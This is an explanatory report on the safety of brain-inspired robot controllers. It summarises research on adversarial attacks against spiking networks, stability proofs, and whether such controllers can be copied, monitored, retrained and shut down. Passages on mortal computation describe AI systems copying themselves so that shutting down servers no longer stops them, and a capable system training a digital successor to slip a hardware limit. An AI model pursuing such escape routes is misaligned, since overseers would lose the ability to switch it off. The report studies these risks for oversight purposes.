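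Researchers can also test whether a direction in the activations affects the model's behaviour by pushing the activity along it and watching what changes. This provides the kind of evidence needed to answer the third question. It concerns the network's internal concepts, whereas most methods for spiking networks only show which inputs are important.

A feature with a convincing name may not be something the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a model's activity can be broken up into features in more than one way, so two researchers could find different "mechanisms" in the same network. Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

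Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced the causes of the model's behaviour directly through its neurons.

This finding weakens one argument for brain-like controllers, that their neurons have clear roles while those in deep-learning networks have roles too mixed to separate. But it doesn't make large models transparent. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) described detailed analysis of a network's inner workings as slow, specialist work, still limited to toy models and small parts of larger ones.

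Deep learning's lead is also smaller in robots than in chatbots. Many language models produce written reasoning before they answer, which people can read, although it can leave out what really drove the answer. Most robot controllers, spiking or not, output only joint positions or motor commands, though a few models produce a short plan in words before they move. If a robot carries a cup to the wrong side of the kitchen, an inspector usually has no written reasoning to check for the mistake. Interpretability tools built for language models might help with a vision-language-action model, since much of it is the same type of network.

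### Sparse spikes and wiring diagrams

People who expect brain-like systems to be easier to read usually argue that few neurons fire at any moment, so an inspector has less to look at, and that the network, like a brain, has named parts with known functions.

*The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) describes a spiking network that combines both. Each category has its own pathway, and only the pathway for the right category should receive enough input to fire. An observer can see from the pathways which answer the network is about to give, but the same answer can be read from the output. An inspector also wants to know what in the picture led to it.

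Sparse activity can be harder to read than it sounds. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studied an image network with 11.2 million parameters, in which a neuron fired an average of 0.07 times per picture. For each neuron, the researchers identified a group in the previous layer whose firing matched its own more often than expected by chance. The neuron usually stayed silent until between 5% and 16% of that group fired together, and the activity reliably indicated what the picture showed only during these rare bursts. How many members fired seemed to matter more than which ones. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would miss this. These results are correlations, and the researchers haven't yet tested them by disturbing the groups. Inspectors can't ignore the silent neurons either, since Nguyen and colleagues found that silence was an important part of the explanation.

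A region's name shows which part of the brain its builders meant to copy. The name is a good guide to what the region does if they also designed how it works, as with the model of the basal ganglia that switches a simulated humanoid between walking and drawing. But it doesn't reliably indicate what the region has learned, since Edelman's Darwin VII robots had the same named areas and developed different wiring inside them.

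Neuroscience gives another reason for doubt. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which inspired the "liquid" networks, in 1986. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. Researchers have learned a great deal from both, but they still can't fully explain how either animal behaves. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly each one affects the next, and it leaves out chemicals that spread between cells and change how a whole circuit responds. *Rare Events, Real Signals* makes a similar point about the cortex, where the anatomy alone doesn't determine which groups of neurons will act together.

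This comparison is somewhat unfair to a simulated brain. Its engineers know the strength of every connection as well as its route. They can record all the activity, restore the network to an earlier state and rerun the same second with one neuron switched off, which biologists can't do with a worm. The objection applies fully only to living cultures, for which researchers don't even have the wiring diagram.

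But engineers have the same access to a deep-learning network, so that access gives a simulated brain no advantage. Some brain-inspired controllers are easier to read because people designed their parts, such as the neuron in the plug-insertion robot that fires when the robot has found the wrong socket. A few hand-designed parts would give a deep-learning robot the same benefit, which a spiking robot loses wherever its parts are trained instead of designed.

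## How well spiking controllers withstand noise, attack and unfamiliar conditions

When engineers can't read what a trained network has learned, they have to predict its behavior from tests. Most tests use typical inputs, but a working robot also has to handle sensor noise, places where it was never tested and possibly deliberate attacks.

Deliberate attack is the hardest of these to test for. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to cause an error. With images, researchers usually limit how far each pixel can change. A common limit is 8 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255, or about 3% of the range. People barely notice such a change, but it can make an image network mistake a cat for a truck. The tester normally has full access to the network's weights, which few real attackers would have, so these tests measure how badly a network can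 fail rather than how often it will.

### Why spikes might help

Several early studies found spiking networks harder to fool than conventional ones. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, report that one study needed larger changes to make a spiking network fail, and another found that leaky neurons resisted better than non-leaky ones.

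There are good reasons to expect this. As the earlier worked example showed, a small change to a weight usually leaves a neuron's output unchanged. Because of the threshold, a slightly dimmer pixel can also leave the output unchanged. The leak then gradually removes any disturbance left in the membrane potential. Spikes are also all-or-nothing, so a disturbance can't make one slightly larger or smaller.

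But a tiny change can still tip a neuron that is about to fire. Wang and colleagues calculate how the risk depends on a neuron's distance from its threshold. If random noise with standard deviation σ is added to the potential V of a silent neuron, the probability that the neuron wrongly fires is:

P = 1 − Φ((V_th − V) / σ)

Here V_th is the threshold, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Suppose the threshold is 1 and σ is 0.05. A neuron at 0.8 wrongly fires about once in 30,000 steps, but a neuron at 0.95 does so about once in six. Random noise pushes some neurons near the threshold up and others down, while an adversarial change can push many of them in whichever direction does the most harm.

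Wang and colleagues also tested an undefended spiking network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 93.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At an attack strength of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 14.1% when the attack altered each picture once, and to zero when the attack refined the change over seven steps. Any natural protection the network had was too weak to withstand the seven-step attack.

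### How a weak test makes a network look safe

A tester usually finds harmful changes to an image by following the gradient, which indicates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. Because a spike has no usable gradient, the tester needs a surrogate gradient, and many researchers reuse the one from training. A surrogate that worked for adjusting the weights may be a poor guide to which pixels matter. If so, the test finds few errors and the network looks robust even though harmful changes exist, a problem researchers call gradient obfuscation.

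The choice of surrogate can determine how well an attack works. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tested attacks on a spiking transformer that correctly classified 84.3% of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At 8/255, one published method caused errors on 2.8% of pictures, while the paper's own method, which fits the surrogate to the network under test, caused errors on 100%. The training surrogate caused errors on 99.9%, so the usual practice isn't always misleading. But on a CIFAR-10 network that had received defensive training, the training surrogate caused errors on 28% of pictures and the fitted one on 62%.

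In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) tried 19 surrogates, or approximations of the gradient, on each picture and counted a failure if any of them caused an error. Their spiking network classified 89.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In a one-step test at 8/255, its accuracy was 54.8% with the training surrogate alone and 41.1% with the full set. The most effective single surrogate left accuracy at 50.4%, so different surrogates must have caused errors on different pictures. The least effective left it at 88.8%, and a tester who used only that one would have thought the network almost immune. A ten-step test with the full set reduced accuracy to 26.1%.

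Schmolli and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable with those for conventional networks, whose gradients a tester can calculate exactly. A fairer comparison uses no gradients at all. The test repeatedly alters a picture, looks at the network's output and tries again, in the same way for both kinds of network. They ran it at 8/255 on their spiking network and on the conventional network from which they had converted it:

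| Tries per picture | Spiking network, % correct | Conventional network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| 500 | 52.3 | 61.1 |
| 1,000 | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| 5,000 | 36.3 | 32.7 |

The spiking network did better only after 5,000 tries. Schmolli and colleagues present this as greater resilience, and they found a similar lead at 5,000 tries in a second pair of networks. But the spiking network had received 80 more rounds of defensive training after conversion, which might explain its lead of less than four points.

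On a harder task with 200 categories, the spiking network was much less robust to attack than the conventional one. Both classified about 58% of unaltered pictures correctly. At an attack strength of 4/255, accuracy fell to 23.5% for the conventional network and 8.9% for the spiking network, although the spiking network faced the more demanding set of surrogates.

### Local learning and sparse gradients

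Networks that learn by more brain-like rules can be even easier to misjudge. Lin and Sengupta studied three methods that do not send a precise error signal back through the network's own weights. One of them, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random numbers instead. Spiking networks trained with these methods correctly classified 63% to 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 75% to 77% for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

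Lin and Sengupta conclude that the apparent resilience of the locally trained networks at perturbations from 8/255 to 16/255 was "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation". The usual test chose its attacks using the same random feedback that the networks used for learning, and this feedback often pointed the attacks in ineffective directions. When Lin and Sengupta calculated the gradient through the networks' real weights instead, accuracy fell much further. They found the same pattern with handwritten digits and with event-camera recordings. Weak attacks are also a problem for defence, because a network that trains only against weak adversarial inputs learns to resist only weak ones.

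Spiking networks still lost less accuracy under the stronger test than conventional networks of the same design, which had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. Lin and Sengupta attribute this to the all-or-nothing signals. But their test still needed a surrogate only for the spiking networks, so part of the difference may again come from the measurement.

The same doubt applies to *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026). An undefended spiking network had 73.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and kept 40.6% under an attack of strength 8/255. A well-known defended network had kept only 22.7%, though its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 92.7%. Luu and Luu attribute the difference to sparse gradients, where the gradient is zero for most pixels. Much of this sparsity came from a layer that passes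 on only the largest value in each small patch. When they replaced it with a layer that averages the patch, accuracy rose to 75.3% on unaltered pictures but fell to 33.3% under attack.

Sparse gradients could mean that fewer pixels influence the output, which would be a true defence, or they could merely hide the influential pixels from the test (obfuscation). Luu and Luu found that the gradients kept a stable overall size, which is some evidence against obfuscation, but they acknowledge that it may have affected their figures. A gradient-free test of both versions would help to show which explanation is right. The protection didn't come from spikes alone, since another undefended spiking design's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 2.4% on a version of the task with 100 categories.

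### Defences borrowed from deep learning

The most reliable defence for conventional networks is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Wang and colleagues combined it with a defence designed for spiking networks. During training, they penalise neurons whose potentials lie close to the threshold, and they add random noise to each neuron so that a small disturbance changes its probability of firing only slightly. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as percentages of pictures classified correctly:

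| Training | Unaltered | 1 step | 7 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, plus the threshold defence | 88.8 | 51.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial | 91.3 | 39.1 | 21.2 | 12.9 |
| Adversarial with an extra penalty on sensitivity, plus the threshold defence | 87.3 | 69.2 | 54.6 | 33.1 |

The threshold defence looks better than adversarial training in the one-step test. After 40 steps, it gives almost no protection by itself, but it adds a good deal when combined with adversarial training. Even the best network in the table gets two-thirds of the altered pictures wrong, and it makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the undefended network.

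Some of the improvement may again be due to how robustness was measured. Surrogate gradients are largest near the firing threshold, so moving neurons away from it makes the network harder to test and perhaps also harder to fool. On the task with 100 categories, Wang and colleagues ran a more adaptive test that also allowed for the added noise. After seven steps, their network kept 18.9% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for a rival defence, but after 40 steps the figures were 7.5% and 7.2%.

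Schmolli and colleagues got their best results by giving a conventional network adversarial training and then converting it to a spiking one. The converted network kept 26.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 11.9% for a network that received adversarial training only as a spiking network. Stronger adversarial training before conversion raised the figure to 40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by six points. Spiking controllers can therefore benefit from progress in deep-learning defences, though the result also suggests that spikes don't make such defences unnecessary.

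### Moving spikes in time

Spiking networks respond to the timing of spikes, so an attacker can mislead them by changing when spikes arrive, without adding, removing or strengthening any.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, tested three spiking networks on event-camera recordings of people making 11 different gestures, with each recording divided into ten time bins. The networks classified between 92% and 95% of the unaltered recordings correctly. Moving about 2.5% of the spikes to other bins made each network misclassify at least 98% of the recordings it had previously got right. Moving half as many spikes made the networks misclassify between 68% and 91% of those recordings, depending on the network.

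A check that only counts spikes would miss such a change, since every pixel sends as many as before. The results of Yu and colleagues are better evidence about an attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the network than about everyday sensor noise. They argue that the threat is realistic because event cameras already have small timing errors, but this seems too strong. They chose the most harmful timing changes using full knowledge of the network, while a camera's errors are closer to random. A tenth of a whole gesture is also long compared with a normal event camera's timing errors.

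The data format made a large difference. The networks above received only a yes or no for each pixel and time bin, so moving one spike could switch a signal on or off. When Yu and colleagues gave the networks the number of events instead, the same total shifting caused errors on 65% of recordings for one network, compared with almost 100% before. This makes sense because a bin with five events looks much like a bin with six. But many neuromorphic chips accept only yes-or-no inputs, so this protection may not be available on the hardware spiking networks are meant for.

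Adversarial training helped very little here. One network trained against small shifts in time correctly classified only 22.9% of unaltered recordings, down from about 95%, and 9.7% of recordings with similar shifts. Another version correctly classified 48.3% of unaltered recordings but did no better under attack. Both networks would be too inaccurate to use in a robot, even without an attack.

All of these experiments used classifiers, so they don't show what would happen to a moving robot. A robot that misreads one moment of camera data may recover a fraction of a second later, or its mistake may take it somewhere that makes the next reading worse. There is even less evidence about unfamiliar conditions that no attacker has created. The liquid-network drone found a red chair on a patio, and the Delft drone's controller moved from a simulator to real flight. Both results are encouraging,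 but each covers a single task, and good performance in one new place doesn't show how much could go wrong in another.

### What a stability proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can set such a limit. A robot and its controller form a closed loop, in which the controller sends a command, the robot moves, the sensors measure the result and the controller responds. The loop is stable if the effects of a disturbance stay limited and then fade. For a robot balancing a pole, this means the pole returns to upright after a push instead of swinging further with each correction.

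Petri, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication*, prove a result of this kind for a robot or other machine whose sensors send spikes to its controller. Two neurons handle each measurement. One accumulates the measurement while it is positive, and the other while it is negative. Each fires when its total reaches a threshold, then starts again from zero. If the threshold is 0.1, the first neuron fires every half second when the measurement stays at 0.2, and every twentieth of a second when it stays at 2. At the receiving end, a filter keeps a running total, adding a fixed amount for each positive spike and subtracting a fixed amount for each negative spike. The total fades over time, which gives the controller a smooth signal.

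The proof works because the running total of the spikes stays close to that of the measurement. Petri and colleagues set the size of each spike equal to the threshold, so the controller has received all of the accumulated measurement except what remains in the two neurons, which is always less than one spike each. The neurons have no leak, so none of the total is lost. After filtering, the error therefore stays within a limit that depends on the size of the spikes, not on the size of the measurement.

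From this they derive conditions under which the whole loop satisfies:

distance(t) ≤ max { β(distance(0), t), γ(d), γ(w), γ(α) }

The distance is how far the system is from its target state. The term β depends on where the system started and shrinks to zero over time. The others depend on d, the largest disturbance so far; w, the largest sensor noise; and α, the size of the spikes. The function γ is zero when its input is zero and grows as its input grows. Suppose the last three terms for a robot arm are 2 centimetres, 1 centimetre and half a centimetre. Wherever the arm starts, it will eventually stay within 2 centimetres of its target. Without any disturbance or noise, it would stay within half a centimetre. Engineers can reduce that remaining error with smaller spikes, but the neurons will then usually have to fire more often.

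The result is much stronger than passing a test because it holds for every disturbance and every pattern of sensor noise up to a given size, including patterns an attacker chooses. It also rules out neurons firing infinitely often in a finite time, which no real device could do.

The guarantee holds only if engineers have equations for how the machine moves and what its sensors measure, and if the rest of the loop has a suitable stability property without the spikes. Petri and colleagues show that engineers can always meet these conditions for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, as long as the commands can influence every unstable motion and the sensors can reveal it. They also give conditions for some nonlinear systems, with a simulated single-link robot arm as their example.

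In this design, only the connection from the sensors to the controller uses spikes, and the controller is a set of ordinary equations. The proof also assumes that the spikes arrive as the neurons sent them, so it does not cover attacks that delay them on the way, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

### Why large learned controllers lack such proofs

Stability proofs suit controllers that engineers design from equations, such as the spiking pole-balancer described earlier, because each part has a known effect and the target state is a short list of numbers. A large learned network also consists of known equations, but it has millions or billions of weights. A proof has to bound the network's output for every possible input, and simple bounds loosen with each layer until they are almost useless. Exact calculations avoid this problem but quickly become too slow as the network grows,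 as with the guaranteed explanations described in the last section.

The robot's surroundings also make stability hard to prove. For a camera-guided robot, engineers would need equations for how the picture changes as the robot moves through a room full of people and furniture. For a task like tidying a kitchen, they would also have to define the target state mathematically.

Deep-learning controllers are in much the same position. Engineers can prove stability for small ones when they know the physics of the machine, but there seems to be no comparable proof for a vision-language-action model. For classifiers, researchers have developed certificates, which are proofs that no change to a particular input below a certain size can alter the answer. One method calculates the highest and lowest values each unit could reach if every pixel varied within the limit. If the correct category's lowest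 possible score is still above every other category's highest, the answer cannot change. Yu and colleagues note that others have adapted such methods to spiking networks. Each certificate covers only one input, and most cover changes in brightness or in the number of spikes, but not in spike timing.

A controller that keeps learning while the robot operates is harder to prove stable, whether it is spiking or deep-learning, because a result about one set of weights may not hold for the next. Stability is even harder to guarantee for living neurons because nobody knows their learning rule. Even perfect stability only guarantees that the robot will settle close to its target, which could still be the wrong one.

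## Whether these systems can be corrected, copied, monitored and shut down

If a robot settles on the wrong target, people have to notice and correct it. With a deep-learning controller, they mostly rely on freezing the weights, copying them, testing the copy, restoring an earlier version if an update goes wrong, retraining the network, and switching the robot off if nothing else works. The first five are easy because the weights are numbers that people can read and rewrite exactly. Some brain-inspired controllers also store their weights as numbers, but others don't.

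### The six operations on three kinds of hardware

| Operation | Digital neuromorphic chip | Analogue chip | Living culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Turn learning off | Stop writing, though stored weights may still drift | Not possible while the cells live |
| Copy | Exact | Approximate | No method |
| Test the copy | Valid, apart from small timing differences | Each device needs its own test | No copy to test |
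| Restore | Reload saved weights | Rewrite them approximately | Not possible |
| Retrain | Yes | Yes, but some memories wear out | Feedback, with uncertain results |
| Switch off | Saved weights survive | Weights may survive, with drift | Stops the robot; the cells keep changing or die |

A digital chip such as Loihi 2 can be corrected, copied, monitored and shut down much like an ordinary computer. Because a network's layout on the chip affects the timing of its spikes, a careful tester would copy the layout along with the weights. Backups go out of date if the chip learns while it works. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, point out that reading and rewriting a neuron's weights at every update would interrupt the chip's work, but an hourly backup would be much less of a burden.

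The weights stored on an analogue chip can change even when nothing is updating them. *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology* (2024) measured a loss of about 0.1 bits of precision a day over one week. Losing one bit doubles the typical error, so a week at that rate makes the error about 60% larger. Temperature also affects accuracy. Without a circuit adjustment to compensate, the chip's accuracy at recognising digits fell to 77.7% at 10°C and 70.9% at 60°C. A robot that passed its tests in a warm laboratory could therefore behave differently in a cold warehouse, even with the same software.

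To copy weights onto an analogue chip, engineers write each one, read it back and correct it. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they can only write a weight accurately if they can read it accurately, and that leakage and interference between circuits distort the reading. In simulations, *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) found that copying errors below a certain size had a negligible effect on accuracy. But average accuracy can stay the same while the answers to a few rare inputs change, and a safety tester may care about those inputs.

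Copying works worst when the computation depends on the physical quirks of a device. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, used memristors, components whose resistance depends on the signals they have received. They fed spoken digits into sets of three memristors and trained an output layer to interpret the responses. When they trained a separate output layer on each of three sets and moved it to a fourth set of the same design, accuracy was 28.2%, 67.8% and 81.8%. A single output layer trained on all three sets reached 92.4% on the fourth. Training on several sets is a promising way to make copies reliable, though it works best when the new device falls within the range of variation seen in training.

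Engineers can also retrain on the device, so that learning compensates for the hardware's flaws. However, *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) puts the life of such memories at roughly a million to a billion writes. At one update a second, a memory cell that lasts a million writes would wear out in less than 12 days.

A living culture is the hardest of the three to oversee, because it changes over time and nobody has a record of the strengths of its connections to save or reload. An operator can stop the robot immediately by disconnecting the software that turns spikes into movements, but the cells keep changing while disconnected.

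### Why a safety test expires

A test shows how a controller behaved with the weights it had at the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, says that for each update, engineers should identify which safety checks need repeating and test the new controller together with its monitors and emergency fallback. Some earlier results remain useful after an update, but *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) says that none is "self-renewing", meaning that none stays valid automatically.

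In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier performance planners for self-driving cars can lose when they are updated. They further trained two deep-learning planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven batches of recorded driving, then ran simulations of 56 scenarios lasting 20 seconds each. Before the updates, PlanTF had passed 32 of these scenarios and Diffusion Planner 48.

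| Update method | PlanTF: passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Train only small added layers | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, plus replay of old examples | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Added layers, plus protection of directions used by earlier batches | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

The second row shows that simple limits on learning may not protect what a system can already do. The added layers had only about 0.6% as many weights as Diffusion Planner itself, yet training them made the planner fail more than half of the tests it had passed. The damage also depended on the order of the training batches. The planner's driving score fell from 0.823 before any update to 0.318 with the batches in their original order, but only to 0.776 with the order reversed.

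A simple retest can also miss damage from an update. When Li and colleagues compared PlanTF's planned paths with recorded ones, the updated planner looked better than the original in 6 of 12 runs, but it did worse in all 12 when it drove in simulation.

These engineers updated the planners offline and could have rejected a bad update before any car used it. The makers of a robot that learns on the job can't do this unless they build in a pause. Byrnes expects future brain-like systems to learn continually, and there is a reasonable case for allowing it. *Position* (2026), which favours continual learning after deployment, argues that designers give up performance when they freeze a controller that still receives useful feedback. It also recommends evaluating such systems continually. That would help, but monitoring a working robot often reveals a new fault only after the robot has acted on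 it.

### What limits on plasticity can do

One way to make learning safer is to restrict which connections can change, and by how much. Hajizada and colleagues designed a spiking network that recognises objects by comparing them with stored examples, called prototypes. Each prototype belongs to one neuron, and the neuron with the closest match gives the answer. Only that neuron then learns, by this rule:

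w ← w + α ( r x − |r| y w )

Here w is the neuron's list of weights, x is the input, and y measures how well the two match. The feedback r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each neuron has its own learning rate, α, which changes as its answers prove right or wrong. Suppose one weight is 0.6, the corresponding input is 0.8, y is 0.9 and the answer is correct. The weight rises to 0.73 if α is 0.5 but only to about 0.61 if α is 0.05, so a neuron that has settled at a low α barely changes.

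If no prototype is close enough, the network assigns an unused neuron to the new object and doesn't change the neurons already in use. The stricter version on Loihi 2 never changes a prototype after writing it, and responds to a mistake by adding another.

Hajizada and colleagues taught the network 40 kinds of object one after another. Its accuracy on each kind fell by an average of 13 percentage points from its peak, compared with 65 points for a conventional network that simply kept training. The write-once design should also make oversight easier, because an engineer could list the prototypes added since the last safety test and delete any that cause trouble. But new prototypes can change old answers, so the engineer would still have to repeat the old tests. For example, if a robot that recognises dogs adds a prototype for a toy dog, a real dog might match the new prototype better than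 the old one.

Another approach is to leave the weights alone and change something easier to reverse. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a controller that adapts by searching for a better prompt, a set of numbers that determines which behaviour a fixed network produces. Removing the prompt restores the earlier behaviour. But even perfectly restored behaviour may be unsafe if the requirements have since changed. In experiments with software agents, *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that some programs that had passed the old tests failed after the rules on permissions changed. A robot's fallback controller likewise needs retesting when requirements change, for example after someone fits a heavier arm.

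### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed the term "mortal computation" for learning that can't be moved off its device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his explanation that such a computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because another machine can run the same program with the same weights.

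Hinton's motive was to save energy. According to CSER's summary of his argument, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that every machine computes exactly the same thing. A machine that learns could do without that precision by learning to work with the peculiarities of cheap, low-power analogue parts.

Suppose a device should add two signals, but one connection passes 20% too much current and the other 20% too little. Learning compensates by setting the weights to about 0.83 and 1.25, and the sum comes out right. Those weights correct for the flaws of that particular device. If an engineer copies them to a second device with the opposite flaws, the first signal counts for about two-thirds of its value and the second for one and a half times its value.

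Another device can still acquire the knowledge by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Digital copies can study different data and combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Largely for this reason, Hinton thinks digital systems are probably much better at acquiring knowledge than biological ones.

Mortality seriously hinders oversight because a mortal controller cannot be copied. Testers can run a thousand copies of a digital controller at once and put some through dangerous situations, but with a mortal controller they have only the original, and every test may change it or wear it out. They could train a digital imitation and study that instead, but it would be least reliable in unusual situations that were missing from its training, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

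The benefit is that a mortal system can't easily spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that if an AI system could reliably copy itself to other computers, shutting down servers would no longer stop it. A mortal system exists in one place, so people can switch it off there. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton warned that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

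This protection is limited, because a capable system could train a digital successor to imitate it without copying any weights, though this would be slow. Manufacturers also have good commercial reasons to make learning transferable, as the memristor experiments did. Digital systems can have some of the same protection. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes ways to tie digital weights to particular chips, for example by using tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that stolen weights won't run properly elsewhere. The maker could still produce authorised copies for testing, which seems better for safety than a system nobody can copy.

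Among the robots described so far, only those controlled by living neurons are fully mortal, meaning that what they have learned cannot be copied and is lost when the neurons die. A controller on a digital neuromorphic chip can be saved and run on another chip, like any other software.

### Networks that assemble themselves

Some laboratories make artificial hardware that would be almost as hard to copy as a living culture. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Can Rager and Kyle Webster, 2023) examines networks made from metal nanowires. To make one, a researcher puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, and signals pass between them where they cross, so every device has different wiring.

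*Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a network stores memories. The wires are usually silver, with a thin coating that separates them where they cross. A voltage pulls silver ions across the gap, where they form a conducting filament that strengthens the connection. The filament dissolves after the voltage stops, so the memory lasts from milliseconds to seconds. A large voltage can also change the network's layout permanently by heating a wire until it breaks, and a new filament may then form across the break.

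Rager and Webster call the first kind of change reweighting and the second rewiring, and they argue that controlling the two is the main obstacle to using nanowires for AI. They say researchers need more input and output connections, better ways to turn data such as images into electrical signals, and materials with both short-term and long-term memory. Researchers also need to predict how large numbers of junctions switch and to understand how networks behave near the point where signals neither die out nor spread everywhere. Engineers can only apply signals at the electrodes and see how the whole network responds, so they can't set a single junction as they would set a single weight in a digital network.

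Rager and Webster are concerned about monitoring because of how the hardware is manufactured. Advanced conventional chips need cleanrooms and very precise equipment, which limits who can make them. If nanowire networks became useful and hobbyists could buy kits to make them, governments would find it much harder to know who was building advanced AI. Rager and Webster compare this to the problems of biosafety and 3D-printed weapons.

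They also answer several objections. One is that the field is moving too slowly to matter, and they respond by asking for proper forecasts. Another is that researchers could simulate the networks on ordinary computers and study them there. They reply that large physical systems are often impractical to simulate, and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. A third is that production might always need expensive equipment, and they point out that molecular biology tools were also once limited to specialist laboratories.

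The monitoring argument holds if its premises are true, but a useful network would need more than cheap wires. It would also need electrodes, ordinary electronics and some way to train it. Rager's own online summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* concludes that advanced AI is less likely to come from nanowires than from standard hardware, because of the investment in standard designs and the difficulty of making nanowire devices.

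Researchers have made some progress since 2023, though most demonstrations use the network as a fixed "reservoir" that transforms a signal, and train only an output layer outside it. By 2025, according to Caravelli and colleagues, such systems had recognised speech and predicted how signals would continue. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) also lists accurate online learning of handwritten digits. In a memory task, positive and negative feedback turned short-term memories into longer-term ones within the network itself. Rager and Webster had said that long-term memory would increase their concern. But Caravelli and colleagues still list basic open questions, including how many states a network can learn and how much energy it would need for real tasks. The closest work to robotics they mention is a simulation of tracking and swarming.

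Inspecting these networks has become a little easier. Tau Anzoátegui, Diaz Schneider and colleagues produced wiring maps from microscope images in *Nanowire networks' interconnection graphs from their photomicrographs* (2026). One network had 66,435 wire segments and 121,217 apparent connections. Some of those connections don't exist, because wires that cross in a photograph taken from above don't always touch, and the gap between them may be too small for visible light to reveal. An auditor would have an unreliable map that also doesn't show how strong each connection is.

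### Why counting operations fits poorly

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of how capable a system might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the ordinary arithmetic steps of a computer. A spiking chip mostly performs synaptic operations, in which one spike passes through one connection, and the Act doesn't specify how to convert these into floating-point operations.

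Rager and Webster estimate that one synaptic operation is equivalent to about 10 floating-point operations. By that estimate, the EU threshold equals 10²⁴ synaptic operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ of them a second would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the threshold. Their figures imply that the human brain has about 600 trillion connections, so a brain would match that machine's speed if each connection carried a signal between one and two times a second.

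The time needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the exchange rate. If one synaptic operation were worth 100 floating-point operations, the machine would reach the threshold in about three years. If it were worth one, the machine would take more than 300 years. The estimate of 10 comes from a single comparison of two networks that classified handwritten digits. The comparison covered running the networks, not training them, and Rager and Webster warn that other tasks could give a different figure.

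A thousand such machines could reach the threshold in less than 12 days, rather than the 32 years one would take, if they could divide the training between them. The 32-year figure therefore doesn't show that neuromorphic AI is safely below the threshold. A spiking system that reached the threshold might not be as capable as a deep-learning model that did, because regulators chose it with deep learning in mind and nobody knows how the capability of large spiking systems would grow with computation.

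Even a reliable conversion rate would leave two problems. In a nanowire network or a living culture, currents and chemical changes happen continuously, so there may be no separate operations to count. And if a robot never stops learning, its total number of training operations keeps rising even if it isn't becoming more capable. Counting still works for spiking controllers that engineers train by gradient descent on ordinary processors, because most of the computation happens before the network reaches the neuromorphic chip.

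## Where the goals of brain-inspired robots come from and how they can go wrong

The engineers who train a robot choose a reward or a set of recordings for it to imitate, and training strengthens whatever behaviour does well by that measure. A regulator who knew exactly how much computation the training used would still not know what goal the robot had learned.

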